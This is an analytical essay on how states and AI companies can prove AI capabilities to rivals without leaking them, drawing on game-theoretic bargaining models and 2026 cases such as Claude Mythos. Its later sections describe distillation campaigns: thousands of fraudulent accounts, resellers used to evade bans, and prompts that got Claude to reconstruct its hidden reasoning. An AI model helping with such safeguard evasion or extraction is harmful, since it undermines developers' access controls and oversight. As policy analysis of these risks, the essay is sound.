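# How to prove AI capabilities to a rival without handing them over

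## Why showing a capability can give it away

Governments and companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) sometimes want a foreign rival to know what their systems can do. A rival may back down in a dispute if it believes a capability is strong, and may see less need to race or strike first if it believes a promise of restraint. The difficulty starts with private information, which is what one side knows about its own strength or aims and the other does not. A reveal is a deliberate act by a state, or a company in its territory, that lets a rival learn of a capability. Evidence good enough to convince a suspicious rival usually contains more than the fact it was meant to prove, and the extra information the rival gets is the leak.

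Suppose a state has a model that finds flaws in widely used software that no one else can find, including some in a rival's power grid, and it wants the rival to believe this. If it simply announces the capability, the rival has little reason to believe it, because a state without such a model could say the same thing. The state could hand over ten flaws as proof. The rival's engineers would confirm that the flaws are real, but they would also fix all ten within days and learn what kind of mistake the model is good at spotting. Or the state could let the rival's experts test the model on their own problems. That would convince them, but it would also give them outputs they could use to train their own model.

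The American company Anthropic was in roughly this position in April 2026, although it wanted the flaws fixed. It announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) withheld most of the details because over 99% of the flaws had not yet been patched, and they acknowledged that this made some of their claims hard to verify. They published digital fingerprints of the documents on the withheld flaws so that readers can check those documents later. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) showed three flaws, all of which the software's maintainers had already repaired. A company that wants flaws repaired can wait for the patch without losing anything, but a state that is saving flaws for a war loses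 the use of any it shows.

### Arrow's paradox and the hold-up model

The underlying problem is the disclosure paradox, which the economist Kenneth Arrow described in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). A buyer cannot tell what a piece of information is worth until he has it, "but then he has in effect acquired it without cost". Arrow, who was asking whether competitive markets would spend enough on research, added that any one purchaser can reproduce the information at little or no cost, that using it in production reveals at least part of it, and that employees take it with them when they change firms.

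A buyer who cannot inspect information before paying for it may offer only what such information has been worth on average. *Conditional Recall* (2025) points out that sellers of the best information then get too little for it and leave, which lowers the average and leads buyers to offer even less. Something similar should happen with boasts about secret weapons. A rival that has heard many of them will believe a true one no more than the average one, and so will rate the strongest state as average.

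Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *NDAI*, write the paradox down as a small game. A seller has an idea of value ω, somewhere between 0 and 1, and only she knows the figure. She can disclose any part of it, d, from nothing up to the whole. Whatever she keeps back is worth only a fraction α₀ of its value to her, because she can develop it less well without the buyer's money. After the disclosure the buyer has two choices:

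- If he pays a price P, he gets d − P and she gets P + α₀(ω − d).
- If he uses what he has seen and pays nothing, he gets d and she gets α₀(ω − d).

For any positive price, d is more than d − P, so the buyer does not pay. The seller can work this out in advance. Her payoff will be α₀(ω − d), which shrinks as she shows more, so she shows nothing and keeps α₀ω. With ω = 0.8 and α₀ = 0.5, she earns 0.4 if she shows nothing, 0.2 if she shows half the idea and zero if she shows all of it. A completed deal would have been worth 0.8 to the two of them together, so half the value is lost. Economists call this a hold-up problem.

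In the case of the two states, the price P is whatever the rival gives up because it believes the capability is real, such as making a concession or withdrawing a threat. α₀ is the fraction of the capability's value that the state keeps if the capability stays secret. A state that expects to fight, and whose secret weapon will work when used, has an α₀ near 1 and little reason to show anything. A state that strongly prefers to avoid fighting has a low α₀, because a weapon can't deter a rival that doesn't know about it.

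The analogy is imperfect, because a state is worse off than the inventor in one way and better off in another. A cheated inventor earns nothing on the part she disclosed, but a state may have to face that part in the hands of an enemy, so its payoff can be negative. However, the investor wants the idea itself, while a state only needs its rival to accept a fact about the capability, which it can in principle prove without giving the capability away. How far this is possible varies a good deal, because sometimes the fact is most of the secret. Stephenson and colleagues give the example of the Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb programme. News that a controlled nuclear chain reaction had worked would have steered competing programmes away from dead ends, even without any explanation of how to do it.

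### Why commercial remedies do not carry over

Firms do sell ideas, so the paradox cannot be as absolute as the model makes it. But legal protection is thin even among firms, where an inventor can take out a patent or have the buyer sign a non-disclosure agreement, and sue if he cheats. Arrow imagined a researcher who finds, after long tests, that a certain metal resists high heat. Another inventor who hears of this and starts testing chemically related metals is already using the discovery, and no patent office could draft a claim to stop him. Anton and Yao (2008), in *Attracting Skeptical Buyers*, add that unauthorised use is hard to prove, especially against a buyer who was already working on something similar. They cite a survey in which nearly half of 243 corporations would not look at an unsolicited idea until the inventor had waived confidentiality. Firms also tend to rely more on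 secrecy for more significant inventions, a pattern that Anton and Yao (2004) set out to explain.

Rival states share no court that could order one to pay the other for copying a capability it was shown. A rival worth impressing will normally have its own AI programme, so it can claim that it developed the capability independently.

Reputation is the usual substitute for legal protection, and Anton and Yao expect it to matter most where courts are unreliable or corrupt. It keeps investors honest because one who steals a pitch sees fewer pitches afterwards. International politics also lacks reliable courts, but reputation restrains an intelligence service less, because everyone already expects it to copy foreign weapons.

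A cleverer remedy is to give away part of the idea to sell the rest. In *The Sale of Ideas*, Anton and Yao (2002) model know-how that raises a firm's chance of achieving an innovation. Each of two competing firms succeeds with probability α without the seller's know-how, and having all of it raises that probability to θ. A firm earns a profit Π if it is the only one to succeed, and nothing otherwise. The seller first publishes know-how worth r, which both firms may use freely, and the firms then bid for the rest.

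She cannot publish more than she knows, so a generous sample is some evidence of a larger stock. That alone would not stop a slightly weaker seller from publishing everything she has and passing for a stronger one. The contract therefore makes the seller forfeit a bond, L, if the buyer ends up earning nothing, and this happens more often when the seller had little to add. As long as L is smaller than αΠ, the amount published in equilibrium is

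r = L/Π + (1 − L/(αΠ)) × θ

and the seller collects the fraction L/(αΠ) of the value her knowledge adds. Take Π = 100, α = 0.2 and θ = 0.6, so that her knowledge adds 40. With a bond of 5 she has to publish 0.50 of her 0.60, and she earns 10. With a bond of 10 she publishes 0.40 and earns 20. With hardly any bond she gives away nearly everything and earns nearly nothing.

This scheme relies on a competing bidder, a contract that pays out on a verified result, and a third party that holds the bond. Two states in a standoff have none of these. One lesson still applies to them, and I think it is the most useful in this literature for a state. A sender with little to forfeit must give away most of what it has before a sceptic will believe it has the rest.

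In *Markets for Partially Contractible Knowledge* (2005), Anton and Yao also summarise their bolder scheme from 1994. The seller shows one firm everything and then threatens to tell its competitor, so the firm pays her to keep quiet. A state could likewise threaten to pass its flaw-finding model to the rival's other enemies. If it carried out the threat, more attackers would know about flaws in software that its own banks and hospitals run. Stephenson and colleagues propose secure hardware that inspects the idea and deletes it if no deal follows. This helps only if both sides trust the hardware.

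### Four ways to lose by showing

In the hold-up model, the only loss is that the buyer takes the idea. A state that reveals a capability can lose in four ways, and a precaution against one may not protect against another.

The rival may copy the capability. Eleven weeks after the Mythos announcement, the Chinese security firm 360 unveiled a flaw-finding tool that its founder, Zhou Hongyi, called "China's version of Mythos". According to AsiaOne's *China's 360 says it has developed tools to match Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), 360 said the tool had found 3,432 flaws, of which Chinese authorities had confirmed 105. Zhou put Chinese models 20 to 30% behind in base capability and said 360 had made up the difference with security expertise, databases of known flaws and automated tools. So 360 copied the goal but used its own methods. It is hard to say how much the announcement helped, because others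 were already close to the same capability. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported on the day of the announcement that OpenAI was finishing a similar model.

The rival may also respond with a countermeasure, a change that weakens the capability without copying it. A state that fears a flaw-finding model can take its grid controls off the internet and watch its networks more closely. The model still finds flaws, but an attacker gains less from them. *Conceal or Reveal?*, by the political scientists Green and Long (2019), finds that states are more willing to signal a secret capability when it is doubtful that the adversary can respond with countermeasures. They are also more willing when the capability is not unique, because they could replace what they lose.

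Some capabilities become useless once a rival sees them. A clandestine capability loses much of its value when the rival learns of it, and an unpatched software flaw is an extreme case because a single update can fix it. The model that found the flaw can still look for others, so a state planning a demonstration should count its stock of flaws and its ability to find new ones as two separate assets.

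Finally, the reveal may provoke the rival even if nothing technical leaks. Zhou said that such a weapon "cannot be held only by others". In September 2026 China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in an official journal as a serious risk to Chinese infrastructure. Stan (2026), in *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat*, notes that Chen gave no example of an attack. The article is evidence of alarm, but not of a change in policy. Unlike the other risks, provocation gets worse as the proof gets better. A demonstration that leaked nothing would prevent copying, but it would frighten the rival more than a clumsy one would.

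### Strength and restraint

A state may instead want to prove that it is not building some system, or that it has the system but will not use it first. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines the case of the United States, whose rivals might take preventive action if they expect AI to shift the balance of power against them.

Proving restraint requires the sender to reveal much more than proving strength does. One success can prove strength, as ten real flaws would for the flaw-finding model. But one idle data centre is no evidence about other data centres, so the sender has to open up far more of its operations to prove restraint, and everything it opens can leak. More states also have a reason to lie about restraint, because almost any state gains by looking more restrained than it is, while mainly weak states gain by overstating their strength.

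The two messages can also conflict, since proof of a frightening capability makes a promise not to use it both more important and harder to believe. Anthropic's handling of Mythos partly conveyed both. The flaws Mythos found showed what it could do, and the company gave up any use they had for an attack by reporting them for repair. But a foreign government learned nothing from this about which flaws American agencies might be keeping.

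### Why companies make the reveals

Governments built the secret weapons of the twentieth century and could decide when to show them, but private firms now build the leading AI models. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* puts private investment in AI at more than $109 billion in 2024, and quotes OpenAI researchers who think it plausible that private spending on advanced AI now exceeds the military research budget of nearly every country. Firms have their own reasons to show what their models can do. They need customers and investors, and they sometimes want to warn people. Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model to eleven partner organisations and more than 40 others that maintain critical software. It was also in talks with US officials about the model, but it made the announcement itself.

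The US government has since become more involved. An executive order of June 2, 2026 gave the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service, a role in evaluating frontier models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. Ten days later the government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and the company disabled them for everyone, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026). Fried writes for the Hudson Institute that OpenAI accepted a government-supervised rollout of GPT-5.6. Officials also disclose what company models can do. In June one official said that Mythos had found flaws in classified US government systems within hours, according to CNA's *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified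 US government systems, official says* (2026).

A government that plans a reveal therefore starts from whatever its companies have already said, and it cannot take that back. A rival may not distinguish the companies' statements from the government's. Chen's article treated the products of two private firms as a danger to Chinese infrastructure. On its launch page, Anthropic lists China among the states behind cyberattacks and says that the United States and its allies must keep a decisive lead in AI, so a reader in Beijing had some reason to read the page as more than a product announcement.

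## Deciding whether a reveal is worth its cost

Secrecy is also risky. A rival that underestimates a state's strength may refuse a settlement it would otherwise have accepted, and the two may end up in a war that neither wanted. A planner has to weigh this risk against what a reveal would give away. The political scientist James Fearon set out the basic argument in 1995, and most later work on secret weapons starts from his model.

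### How hidden strength causes wars

War destroys things, so two states that could foresee how a war would end would both do better to agree on that result without fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why they often fail to. He imagines two parties dividing $100. Either can go to war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking everything. War is then worth $30 to each, and any split from $31–$69 to $69–$31 is better for both. More generally, if state A would win with probability p and war would cost the two sides c_A and c_B, both prefer any settlement that gives A between p − c_A and p + c_B. Fearon calls this the bargaining range. It exists as long as war is costly and the prize can be divided.

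Two states can fail to reach a deal if one has private information about its strength. Weak states exaggerate their strength to get better terms, so a strong state has trouble being believed when it tells the truth. In July 1914 Russia warned that it would not tolerate an attack on Serbia. The German secretary of state, Jagow, had already written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg".

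Strong states have their own reason to keep quiet, since revealing how they would win can make it harder to win. Japan kept quiet before its war with Russia in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence about both armies. It offered several compromises over Korea and Manchuria, but Russia turned them down because it thought Japan would not dare to fight. Japan could have explained how it planned to win, but then the plan might have stopped working.

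### A worked example

Suppose A and B are in dispute over a prize worth 1. A is either weak, with a 0.5 chance of winning a war, or strong, with a 0.7 chance. A knows which it is, and B thinks the two are equally likely. War costs each side 0.05. Fighting is therefore worth 0.45 to a weak A and 0.65 to a strong one, and A refuses any offer below that figure. B has two sensible offers:

- If B offers 0.65, A accepts whether it is weak or strong, and B keeps 0.35.
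- If B offers 0.45, a weak A accepts and B keeps 0.55. A strong A fights, which leaves B with 0.3 − 0.05 = 0.25. On average B gets 0.40.

So B offers 0.45, and war follows half the time. This is B's best choice, because offering enough to satisfy every possible A would leave it worse off on average than sometimes fighting. B takes this risk only because it is so unsure of A's strength. If a strong A had a 0.58 chance of winning, B would offer 0.53 and there would be no war to prevent. *Peace in the Face of Uncertainty* (2024) models a government facing an opposing group of uncertain military power and finds the same pattern. The government secures peace when the uncertainty is low and risks war when it is high.

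If a strong A proves its strength, both sides can see that war would give A 0.65 and B 0.25, and that peace would save the remaining 0.10. If they split the saving evenly, A gets 0.70 and B gets 0.30, so both get more than they would from war. But the proof may also help B defend itself, which lowers A's chance of winning by some amount d. War is then worth 0.65 − d to A, and an even split gives it 0.70 − d. A would get 0.65 by hiding its strength and fighting, so it reveals its strength only when d is below 0.05.

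| What a strong A does | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| Hides its strength and fights | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| Reveals at no cost, even split | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Reveals with d = 0.03, even split | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Reveals with d = 0.08, even split | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Reveals with d = 0.02, B keeps the whole saving | 0.63 | 0.37 |

A strong A has an edge of 0.20 over a weak one, so proving that edge is worthwhile only if A loses at most a quarter of it. A state whose edge comes mostly from knowing about unpatched software flaws could easily lose more than that in one demonstration.

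The last row of the table shows that bargaining power matters as much as the leak. If B can make a final offer and keep the whole saving, A ends up with 0.65 − d and will accept no cost to reveal. So a state should ask what it can demand once the rival believes it, and whether the rival is likely to agree. War costs also matter because they determine how much there is to share.

The hold-up problem recurs in the row with d = 0.08. B would gain 0.13 from the reveal and A would lose 0.03, so B could profitably promise A a larger share in return for the proof, but A could not rely on the promise.

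Two of the example's assumptions make the reveal look better than it is. The first is that B believes the proof. If B is convinced only with probability b but can use what it learns either way, A's limit on d falls from 0.05 to 0.05 × b, so d has to be below 0.025 for a demonstration that convinces B half the time. The second is that there is only one dispute. In reality, B can also use what it learned in the next one.

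### When even free proof stays hidden

Sometimes d is close to zero. In September 1862, a Confederate army of about 24,000 surrounded a much smaller Union garrison at Munfordville, Kentucky. The Union commander, John Wilder, had already refused several demands to surrender and suspected a bluff. He said that if the enemy was really that strong, there was no reason he shouldn't go and look. A Confederate commander rode along the lines with him and let him count the guns, and Wilder surrendered. The Confederates lost nothing by this because the garrison could not have done much with the information.

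Lindsey (2015), in *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War*, tells this story and explains why such tours are not more common. In his model, a state can prove its strength without using any resources, and if it does, the two sides settle peacefully and share the gain. But the rival also learns from the proof which kind of attack to defend against, which it might otherwise guess wrong. When the state's advantage from a wrong guess exceeds its share of the gain from peace, it keeps the secret and fights. This gives a reason for d in the worked example that requires no technical leak. A rival that learns only that a state is strong in cyberattack, for example, already knows where to spend its defence budget.

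Weak states also hide their capabilities in this model. In 1943 the Allies had no good alternative to invading Sicily, and they pretended to have an army ready to attack Greece. Germany moved forces away from Sicily to meet an attack that was never possible. An overestimate can therefore be as useful to a state as an underestimate, and a rival can't safely conclude that a silent state is weak or that one willing to fight is strong.

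Pretending to be weak is a more active version of the same idea. In the autumn of 1950 China wanted to stop American forces from taking North Korea, yet it moved more than 300,000 troops across the border in secret. American commanders believed there were at most about 70,000 and pressed on. Open mobilisation might have deterred them. Slantchev (2010), in *Feigning Weakness*, explains this secrecy with a model in which the state with the secret makes a demand, and the rival can still arm after rejecting it. A strong state would like the rival to think it strong during talks and weak once fighting starts. It sometimes resolves this conflict by making the modest demand that a weak state would make.

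The numbers from the example can illustrate this, with A now making the demand. Suppose arming late directly reduces B's payoff by 0.08 and lowers a strong A's chance of winning by 0.14, but a weak A's by only 0.05. B then arms if it thinks A is more than one-third likely to be strong, and a strong A feigns weakness half the time. Feints become less frequent when arming is more effective, even though a strong A gains more by preventing it. If arming lowers a strong A's chance by 0.20, B arms as a precaution once it thinks there is a one-in-five chance that A is strong. A then has to make an even smaller demand to avoid alarming B, and it feigns weakness only a quarter of the time.

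Lindsey points out that Slantchev's feints depend on the lack of easy, credible proof. If a strong state could show what it has, it would do so and demand more. Lindsey's own result holds even if proof takes no effort, because revealing its capability would lose the state a battlefield advantage worth more than its share of a peace settlement. Better methods of proof would therefore remove some secrecy between rivals, but not the secrecy that protects a plan of attack.

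### Secret arming

In these models a state already has something to hide. Meirowitz and Sartori (2008), in *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*, start with two states that have no secrets and let them invest in weapons before they bargain. Each chooses to keep the other uncertain about how much it has bought, even though this creates a risk of war. If B were sure that A had bought a certain arsenal and based its offer on that, A could secretly skip the purchase and still get the same offer. B would foresee this, so it could not remain sure. Meirowitz and Sartori suggest that this helps to explain why states spend so much on military secrecy and so often disagree about who is stronger. According to Lindsey, their model becomes peaceful if states can reveal their arms perfectly, so the wars in it result from states being unable to prove what they have.

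Kydd (2000), in *Arms races and arms control*, is more optimistic about what rivals can learn from an arms race. In his account, a race starts when two states have a dispute and at least one may be unable to sustain higher military spending. The race helps show which of them can, and it may make war less likely by reducing uncertainty about relative power. So a state can sometimes prove its strength by outspending its rival, without showing any weapon. In AI this would mean spending on chips and power stations, which are hard to hide. But spending is weak evidence of what a particular system can do, and the rival has to be willing to wait.

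Proof of strength can also backfire because of what it suggests about a state's intentions. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) models a big power deciding whether to attack a small one that may have developed weapons of mass destruction. Inspectors can establish whether the small power is armed, but not whether its leader is the type who might pass the weapons to terrorists. Some big powers always attack and some never do. The rest are opportunists, who attack if they think the small power is unarmed but normally leave an armed one alone.

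An unarmed small power may refuse inspections because doubt about whether it has weapons may deter opportunists. An armed one may refuse too, because if everyone expects ambiguity, the big power may take a sudden display of weapons as a sign of a dangerous leader and attack. The same model has another stable outcome, in which armed states always show their weapons and a state that shows none is assumed to be weak. Which outcome occurs depends on what the players expect, so a planner would have to find out what the rival expects.

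Ambiguity also has a benefit for the big power. In the model, a small power that knows inspectors will expose its weakness always tries to arm, but if doubt already protects it, it may not try. When weapons are expensive enough to develop, every type of big power is better off not knowing whether the small power is armed. When they are cheap, the small power is likely to arm anyway, and some opportunists would rather have the information. Ambiguity can help or hurt the small power, because it offers protection when the small power is unarmed but leads some opportunists to attack by mistake when it is armed.

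Baliga and Sjöström's main example is Saddam Hussein, who told his inner circle that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction but refused to remove all doubt, because he thought his enemies would be more likely to attack if they knew. The United States invaded in 2003 anyway. Ambiguity can deter an opponent that would rather leave an armed state alone, but it does little against one that has decided to attack either way.

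A state may also have more than one audience. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* considers a country with two potential enemies, one that would attack if the country were weak and another that would strike first if the country were building up its strength. Whatever the country proves about its strength encourages one of them to attack. Staying vague can be the best policy, depending on how hawkish the enemies are and how good their intelligence is.

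### When the rival fears future strength

All of this assumes that the rival is wrong about how strong the other side is now. Fearon's other main explanation for war, the commitment problem, applies even when the rival is right. Suppose B knows exactly how strong A is and knows that A will soon be stronger. A would like to promise not to use its future strength to demand more, but nothing can hold it to that promise.

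In one example, A and B dispute a prize that yields 1 every year. Next year's yield is worth 0.9 of this year's, so the whole stream is worth 10 today. A's chance of winning a war is 0.5 now and will be 0.7 from next year on. A war costs B 0.5, again 5% of the total. If B attacks now, it expects 5 − 0.5 = 4.5. If it waits, A can offer it at most the whole of this year's prize, worth 1. From next year A will demand 0.75 a year, the most B will concede to avoid war at the new odds. That leaves B 0.25 a year, worth 2.25 today. Waiting is therefore worth at most 3.25, so B attacks. In Fearon's account, disliking the peace it would have to accept is enough to make B attack, even if it doesn't fear a later attack.

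A reveal can't cure this, and it can create the problem if B had not realised how fast A was improving. This is a particular difficulty with AI, because demonstrating a new system often reveals as much about next year's systems as about the current one. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to the period before one state develops superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It attributes the risk of pre-emptive war to private information and, especially, commitment problems. If that is right, a state that is pulling ahead has less to gain from proving its strength than from limiting it in a way its rival can see. Fearon notes that a rising state can have an incentive to do this, because it may avoid being attacked. Showing strength may also change how carefully both sides develop the technology, and *Uncertainty, information, and risk in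 international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that this effect can go in either direction.

### Three crisis situations that favour a reveal

Green and Long's rule about uniqueness and countermeasures concerns peacetime competition. In *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu try to say when a state should show a secret capability during a crisis. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, published the paper in December 2024. The three built a formal model of an aggressor and a defender in long-term competition, and they name three situations.

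- Revealing to substitute for military action. One side is much stronger than the other realises, so it shows a new weapon in place of sending ships or troops. This is closest to the worked example.
- Revealing to reduce risk. The two sides are about equally strong, but the rival is gambling, perhaps because its leaders feel that they are losing ground at home. The reveal is supposed to make them reconsider and to buy time for talks.
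- Revealing to compensate for battlefield weakness. A state's weapons have done badly in some other war, and rivals have lowered their estimate of it. The report expects Russia to show off more new weapons than the United States in the coming years, because of its performance in Ukraine.

These situations cover states that are ahead, level or apparently falling behind, so nearly any state could find a reason to reveal something. That makes the scheme more useful for deciding what a reveal should achieve than for deciding whether to make one. The reasoning in the risk-reducing case also has a gap. A leader who is gambling because of trouble at home may know the military odds perfectly well, and a new weapon does nothing about that trouble.

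According to the report, the rival has to notice the reveal and revise its estimate, and a state can't arrange this unless it understands how the rival's intelligence services work and how their findings reach the rival's leaders. For the risk-reducing case, it also needs good intelligence about those leaders. Jensen and colleagues warn that pressure to reveal may cause escalation or give the rival time to develop countermeasures. They explain the model without equations, so a planner can't put in figures for a particular crisis and see whether the advice changes. The worked example is much cruder, but it shows how large a loss would outweigh the benefit of revealing.

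### Questions to answer before going further

A planner who can't answer most of these has no basis yet for choosing a form of proof.

1. What does the rival believe now, and what would it do differently if it believed the truth? If it already takes the state seriously, or wants the prize enough to fight a strong opponent, a reveal has costs and no benefit.
2. How much of the gain could the state actually collect? It should have a particular concession in mind, and some reason to expect that the rival will still grant it after seeing the proof.
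3. How far would the reveal lower the chance of winning if talks failed anyway? Even a rough range is useful. In the example 0.03 was acceptable and 0.08 was not, and many real estimates will be less precise than that.
4. How likely is the rival to believe the proof? A half-convincing demonstration can give away as much as a good one.
5. How long would the secret last without a reveal? If the rival's spies or its own engineers will get there within months, the state has less to lose by going first.
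6. Is the rival worried about what the state has today or about what it will have in two years? In the second case, proof of strength may bring forward the attack that it was meant to prevent.
7. What will the rival conclude about the state's aims? Inspectors can count weapons, but the rival will draw its own conclusions about why the state chose this moment to show them.
8. Who else will see it? An ally may be reassured by the same evidence that leads a third country to start its own programme.

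## Working out what an AI demonstration would leak

In the worked example, a single number, d, measured how much a reveal lowers a state's chance of winning if talks fail. A planner can start to estimate d for an AI system by listing what the rival would gain from the demonstration. The rival might learn that the capability is possible, or pick up hints about the method. It might collect outputs to train on, prompts and techniques that draw the ability out, or test problems. In the worst case it would get the weights, the billions of numbers produced by training that make up the model. For each item, the planner has to work out how it could leak, how soon a capable rival could use it, and what would slow the rival down.

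Most of these leaks help a rival to copy the capability, so a convenient unit is months of lead. If the rival would catch up in seven months without help and in five after the demonstration, the demonstration costs two months. (An exploit that stops working once the rival has seen it is a different kind of loss and needs its own count.)

### How long the lead would last anyway

Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one index of model ability. Every leading model on that index since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are mostly Chinese. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, by Edwards and Emberson, reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed models by an average of four months since January.

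Government testers report similar or slightly longer lags. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) estimates the gap for open models at four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025.

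The estimated lag also depends on which capability the testers measure. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in a general text ranking. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the American lead might have collapsed. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported much worse results for the model. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. A planner who wants to demonstrate a cyber capability should use the lag in cyber capability, which may be much longer than the general lag.

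Published lags also need some adjustment. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap between open and closed models is almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones. Most published lags measure the time between public releases, so they leave out any time that either side keeps a model to itself. Chinese labs have also had access to the outputs of American models throughout, so four to seven months is roughly how long a lead lasts when the leader's products are on sale. A lead might last longer if no outsider had ever used the capability.

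### The fact that it is possible

A rival that learns an AI capability exists also learns which research is worth funding, as it would from learning of a working chain reaction. This leak is unusual because the sender wants the rival to believe that the capability exists, and the rival's research managers can use that information as soon as they believe it. No method of proof can prevent this leak, and a more convincing proof makes it worse.

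The usual example is the reproduction of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI released the first of them, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024 and the full o1 in December, according to Epoch AI. In January 2025, about four months after the preview and one month after the full model, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which appeared to reason about as well as o1 at a reported training cost of roughly $6 million.

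That is very fast, but DeepSeek had more to go on than the bare fact that reasoning models worked. OpenAI had said publicly that o1 improved with more reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and with more time to think, which was a substantial hint about method. DeepSeek may also have had outputs from OpenAI's models. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* says Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's paid interface in 2024. And DeepSeek's own researchers may have been working on the same idea before o1's release in September. The reproduction took four months with whatever help these gave, so it is hard to say how much of the speed came from simply knowing that reasoning models worked.

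A rival can redirect its researchers within days, but it still needs computing power to run the experiments. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that the most notable innovations, including reasoning models, have come from organisations with plenty of computing power, and considers replication as a way for labs with less to keep up. The United States had about 74% of the world's high-end AI computing capacity in late 2025 and China about 14%, according to a Federal Reserve estimate cited by Just Security. A demonstration also leaks less when everyone already expects the capability. If three labs are close to it, news that one has succeeded saves the others little work.

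### Hints about method

Rivals can pick up hints about how a system works from technical reports, job advertisements, conference talks and the system's own behaviour. A model that takes ten minutes and costs a great deal per answer probably works differently from one that replies at once. Even a staged demonstration reveals some of this unless whoever runs it delays the answers and hides the cost.

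OpenAI hid o1's raw reasoning and showed users a summary. Hiding the reasoning helps, but rivals try to get around it. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) describes prompts from DeepSeek that asked Anthropic's model Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning as well. Reasoning obtained this way may differ from what the model actually did, but it can still be good enough to train on.

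A rival usually needs weeks or months to benefit from hints, because it has to test them in its own training runs and some will not suit its systems. A sender can give fewer hints by publishing results without explanations. But a rival may not need the method. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that the Japanese company Sakana AI launched Fugu Ultra, which switches between publicly available models, and that the company says it can reach the level of Mythos this way. If that is true, keeping a training method secret protects a developer less than the developer thinks.

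### Outputs a rival can train on

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires some of the same abilities. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. A competitor can do it with any model it can query, and there are several ways to use the answers:

- It can train its model to reproduce them directly.
- It can have the stronger model grade its own model's attempts, and use the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning.
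- It can have the stronger model invent tens of thousands of tasks for its own model to practise on.

On February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese lab, of doing this through more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the labs went through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the labs' traffic with that of ordinary customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one took its place.

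The same month, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from American models and had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions. Google reported similar attempts on its Gemini models.

The speed of these operations matters most to a planner. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. So the sender should assume that a rival will start collecting outputs the day after a capability goes on sale, although the rival then has to train on them.

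None of the three companies had replied publicly when TechInformed reported the accusations. Outsiders can't inspect the account records Anthropic relied on, though it says that the request data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff and that other companies had in some cases seen the same actors. Anthropic also has an interest in the matter, because it supports export controls on chips and used the campaigns to argue that fast Chinese progress isn't evidence that they have failed.

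### How much distillation explains

Anthropic says that Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, disagrees. He accepts that a frontier model's outputs give a weaker model a very good start in learning to reason, but he thinks they are far from the main driver of Chinese progress and that losing them would not hamper the labs much. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* also expects a complete cut-off to be only a temporary setback, and one that would hurt independent labs more than big technology companies. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, points out that the best open-weight models are now strong enough to train others, so labs no longer need to query Claude or GPT.

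Anthropic's own figures fit the sceptical view in at least one case. DeepSeek accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges, so those exchanges can't explain much of what its models do unless it chose them extremely well.

On July 22, 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief science and technology official, wrote that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable 5 to develop Kimi K3 (SiliconANGLE, *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI*, 2026). Moonshot did not answer CyberScoop's request for comment. Moonshot says on its website that Kimi K3 still trails Fable 5 overall.

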